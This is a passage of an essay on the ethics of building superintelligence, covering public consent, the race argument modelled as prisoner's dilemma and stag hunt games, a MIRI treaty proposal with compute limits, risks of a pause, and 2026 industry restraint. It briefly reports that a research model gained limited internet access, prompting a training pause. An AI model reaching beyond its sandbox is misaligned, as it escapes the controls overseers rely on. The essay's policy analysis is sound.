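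*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signers who have little else in common, including Hinton and Bengio, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The number of signers later passed 71,000. The list is evidence of unusually broad support across political and religious lines, but the signers are self-selected and make up fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's people.

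Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collected the main criticisms of it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that a real prohibition would need a global body with dangerous, almost unchecked power. He also thought that banning superintelligence until it was proven safe would block the research needed to make it safe. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

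Krishnan's label is inaccurate, because the statement would leave chatbots, medical AI and other existing systems alone. Ball's objection is more serious, because nobody can say exactly which experiment would cross the line into superintelligence. Tegmark answered that campaigners demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor." Ball replied that child labor laws are far easier to enforce. Citizens can state a principle without drafting the law, but the principle is little use if every possible law would be worse than the problem. Whether the companies need permission is a separate question from whether a ban could be enforced against rival companies and countries.

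Ball's worry about proof applies mainly to the first condition. Mowshowitz concedes that nobody could strictly prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. The statement doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable, how many scientists make a consensus, or how anyone would know that the public had agreed.

### What would count as public buy-in?

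A statute is the most familiar way for a public to give binding consent. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported it and 25% opposed it. The question combined the pause with the ban, so it doesn't show how many would support either alone. If Congress passed such a ban and later voted to lift it for a particular system, that vote would be much better evidence of consent than Congress's present silence, because lawmakers would have to defend their votes and citizens could vote them out. But voters choose representatives for many reasons, and American lawmakers answer only to Americans.

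Voters can decide the question directly in a referendum. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a completed nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. Opponents won with 50.5% of the vote, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and the plant never opened. The result shows that a public can refuse an expensive technology even after it is built. But a referendum can also be a poor measure of consent. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. With a result that close, neither side could have claimed strong public support.

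A citizens' assembly deals better with ignorance. Organizers choose ordinary people by lottery, and the members hear from experts on several sides before they vote. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion and recommended that the country legalize it. In 2018, 66% of voters approved the constitutional change that allowed it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that groups of people who think differently can make better decisions than individual experts, which would be a reason to want such an assembly even if the experts were trustworthy. But 99 people can't consent for millions who never chose them. Ireland avoided this problem by holding a referendum, in which the public could have rejected the assembly's advice.

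An international vote would come closest to including everyone at risk. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. Agreement to lift a ban would be harder to interpret. In the United Nations General Assembly, each country has one vote, and the least populous two-thirds of members have only about 8% of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would fix that but give China and India more than a third of the votes. Under either system, a dictator could consent on behalf of people who have never voted in a free election.

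The best procedure would probably combine assemblies to study the question, national votes to decide it and a treaty to bring the results together. It would also have to keep the companies from manufacturing consent. Advertising can win support, but people who have heard only from the seller haven't given informed consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled hearing colleagues there say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that people wouldn't stop them from building it.

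Voters who consented to launching a superintelligence couldn't withdraw that consent later, as they can with most laws. Some countries already take extra care over decisions that are hard to undo. To amend Sweden's constitution, parliament normally has to pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for superintelligence would give voters time to learn what they had agreed to and a chance to elect people who would vote against it.

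## Is it justified because someone else would build it anyway?

A company can admit that nobody has authorized it to build superintelligence and still argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because a less careful rival would build it instead. The argument predates all of the leading AI companies, and several of their founders have used it.

### The argument in 2000 and in 2026

In 2000, Yudkowsky urged singularitarians to build a superintelligence before somebody built a superweapon. He preferred the superintelligence because a mind can have a conscience. He argued that delay would only postpone the choice, and many people would die of old age in the meantime. He thought a ban would do even more harm. If the Western democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it, just as refusing to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War might have handed victory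 to Hitler. He supported efforts to keep dangerous technologies from spreading but thought it suicidal to stop developing them.

Amodei gave the current version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that nobody could stop AI or even slow it much, because the recipe is simply the right data and enough computing power. If one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He wanted to deny those countries advanced chips so that the democracies could use their lead to build AI more carefully. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay from June, added that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

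Even if all of this is true, it supports taking part in the race but doesn't show that the goal is good. If a chemical plant is going to open in a valley whatever the residents do, they may reasonably prefer a careful owner to a careless one, but they still have no reason to want the plant.

The defense also depends on whether someone else would build superintelligence about as soon, and whether the world would be better off if this particular builder got there first. Almost every builder believes it meets the second condition. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Amodei left OpenAI and cofounded Anthropic in 2021 to build safer AI. Musk started a competing company in 2023, and according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the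 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, he has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him.

Each of these companies gave the others one more rival to worry about, so the first claim became truer as more people acted on it. Karpf objects that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because laws shape what companies can profit from. He is right about companies as a group. Any one of them may truthfully say that the others would go ahead, but a government with authority over all of them can only say that about other governments.

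### Two games

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether that term fits depends on how dangerous the race is.

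Suppose two companies or countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 100 points, and the other side, which has to live under that superintelligence, gets 20. If the winner loses control, everyone gets 0. If both sides hold back, each gets 70. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets an average of 60 if the winner keeps control.

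The first table assumes a 10% chance that the winner loses control, which reduces every score that involves racing by a tenth. Each cell lists one side's score, then its rival's.

| 10% chance of losing control | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 70, 70 | 18, 90 |
| Race | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

Racing brings a side 90 points instead of 70 if its rival holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if its rival races. This is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does and both end up with 54 points, when they could have had 70 if both held back.

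The second table changes only the chance of losing control, to 50%.

| 50% chance of losing control | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 70, 70 | 10, 50 |
| Race | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Now a side that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because 70 is more than 50, but a side that expects its rival to race should still race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

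With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of losing control passes 30%. Beyond that point, restraint requires less trust as the risk rises. At a 40% risk, a side should hold back only if it is at least 71% confident that its rival will too. At a 50% risk it needs to be 50% confident, and at an 80% risk only 14%.

The level of risk at which the game changes also depends on how much mutual restraint is worth. If narrower AI could supply most of the benefits, restraint might be worth 90 points, and the game would change at a 10% risk. If restraint meant that many people died waiting for cures, it might be worth only 50, and the threshold would be 50%.

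Leaders also act on their own estimates of the danger, which may be far from the actual risk. Two optimists who each estimate the risk at 10% will race even if it is actually 50%. Good evidence of danger, shared between rivals, could therefore restrain them more than promises would. Some leaders' estimates seem to be changing. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

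Inspections can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a side gets 70 points for holding back, 90 for racing secretly without being caught, and 40 if inspectors catch it, because of sanctions and a canceled project. Cheating then has a lower average score than holding back if the inspectors have more than a 40% chance of catching it.

In both tables, a second racer adds no danger, but two sides in a hurry would probably take more risks than one. If the rival's project alone had a 50% chance of ending in disaster and joining the race raised that chance above 83%, staying out would be better even though the rival was racing. That is a large increase, which helps explain why a single company finds the race argument so hard to reject.

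The argument is thus weaker the more dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who expects an even chance of disaster and still wants to race has to believe that the rival doesn't see the danger or can't be trusted.

That belief can also be self-fulfilling. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps that one country considers defensive look aggressive to another. An embargo on chips may slow China, but it may also convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz supports the embargo but thinks that describing the situation in such hostile terms makes a good outcome less likely. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, the hostility makes little difference because each would race anyway, but in a stag hunt it could destroy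 the trust they need to cooperate.

### What a ban would require

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disaster is almost certain, every outcome in which anyone races is worth about zero, and being first is no better than being second. They want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with research into better algorithms, but they object to the present attempt more than to the goal itself. According to Bostrom, they still seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

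*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a possible ban. It was written by four researchers at MIRI, which once set out to build superintelligence and now campaigns against it. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Nobody can reliably predict which training run would produce it, so the agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. Runs below 10²² operations would be unrestricted, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and would have exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using existing models and build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

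Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a banned model.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits over time. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 243 times as many. If training efficiency instead doubled every 4.5 months, the pace Chan and colleagues use, the factor would be about 10,000. The agreement would therefore also ban research aimed at more capable general AI. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers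 and intelligence agencies. The MIRI researchers consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

That is probably now the weakest part of the plan, because AI agents can do a growing share of the research and inspectors can't interview them all. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that once AI can largely automate its own development, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. They expect such controls to be more invasive.

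The United States and China would lead the agreement. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, other developers would catch up within a couple of years. Members would therefore pressure countries that refused to join, first through diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting dangerous projects. They might lift the ban once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on which methods worked. The researchers concede that governments lack the will to adopt all this now, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

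### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian companies into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. A temporary pause could become permanent, because leaders might keep putting off the frightening decision to end it.

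Developers might also continue in secret or move to countries that cooperate less, much as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force. From the mid-1920s, it secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union.

Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. If the available computing power doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as much after a five-year pause. The MIRI proposal addresses part of this problem by restricting research, but it would let companies keep making chips.

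Preventing one of these harms can make another more likely. Strict enforcement would discourage covert programs, but it would require a powerful system of control, which Bostrom fears could push the world toward totalitarianism. The MIRI researchers admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the race is a greater threat to freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This is a good reply if the only alternative to a ban is an unrestricted race, but it is weaker against someone who prefers ordinary regulation, such as Amodei's June proposal for compulsory testing and government power to block unsafe models.

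Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms is, and a race could also cause some of them, including a shift to military work. His list is more useful for designing a pause than for rejecting every pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But the leaders are only months apart, so such a pause would be short. A treaty that also covered military projects would avoid the problem of exemptions but would be more likely to last forever. As a more limited option, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centers were idle.

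### Restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 have tested the claim that nobody will slow down. In June Anthropic called for a way for companies and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause advanced AI, according to Quartz. In September Amodei, who had called slowing down untenable in January, asked the whole industry to do it. He wrote that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, and Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). His plan included coordination with authoritarian governments, The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reports. But he wasn't asking anyone to stop training models, according to Anderson Morris in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. His change of mind is a reason to distrust confident claims that restraint is impossible,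 though agreeing with an essay doesn't commit a rival to much.

A company can evidently pause some of its work during a race and still be one of the leaders afterward. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. It is much less certain that a company would stop for long. The September pause lasted 11 days, compared with the 16 months recommended in one scenario of Bostrom's model, and it began only after a safeguard had failed.

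The law may discourage companies from pausing together. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement that made subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) that the subscribers don't object to each company deciding separately to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

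According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought companies could begin without one. The lawsuit is evidence that coordination carries a legal risk, but it doesn't establish that coordination is illegal. No court has ruled on the claim, and several people praising the same essay may not have agreed to anything. If the law keeps the companies from cooperating, Congress could change it.

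Governments have also begun to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control," according to the journalist Catherine Thorbecke. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

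The talks are some evidence against Amodei's January view that authoritarian countries would keep going, because both governments say they want to keep control. But leaders could say this in a stag hunt, where they would mean it, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would hope the other side believed it. A limit on training that both countries could verify would be much better evidence, but they have announced none.

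On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact," which he wants to pursue while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. At least one government outside the two superpowers is therefore willing to lead negotiations. But the proposal doesn't yet bind anyone, and it doesn't include a limit on how capable AI may become. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so Britain isn't planning to legislate first.

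### Should careful people join the companies?

Individuals face the same argument when they decide where to work. A researcher who fears superintelligence may join a leading company, reasoning that someone less careful would otherwise take the job. On October 8, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave these companies.

Talented employees help a company move faster, and their presence can reassure the public that careful people are in charge. Their salaries and shares also give them reasons to overlook problems. The companies answer that careful people can influence the whole industry only by working at its forefront. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was, and that it published its safety research for others to use. The delay also shows the limits of acting alone,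 because OpenAI released ChatGPT first and the race began anyway. A better example of this influence came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees and Altman made the same promise that day.

The claim that someone else would take the job doesn't settle much by itself. If a replacement would do the same work equally well, neither staying nor leaving does much harm. The claim matters more for people who would do the job differently, such as a safety researcher who would block a release that her replacement would approve. It is a poor excuse for an unusually gifted engineer who mainly makes models more capable.

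Resigning from an AI company can itself resemble a stag hunt. A person who resigns alone gives up influence and barely slows the company, but hundreds resigning together might force it to stop. The signers of the July statement have already identified one another. However, their resignations may slow a company less as AI agents take over more of the research.

The Manhattan Project offers a precedent both for quitting such a project and for staying in it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its effort to build one, and the project went on without him. He later campaigned for arms control and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Some of the scientists who stayed urged the government in June 1945 not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and the government rejected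 their advice.

Most of Rotblat's colleagues kept working after their original reason for joining had disappeared. Someone who joins an AI company because of its rivals could easily do the same, and would do well to decide in advance what news about the rivals or the company would justify leaving.
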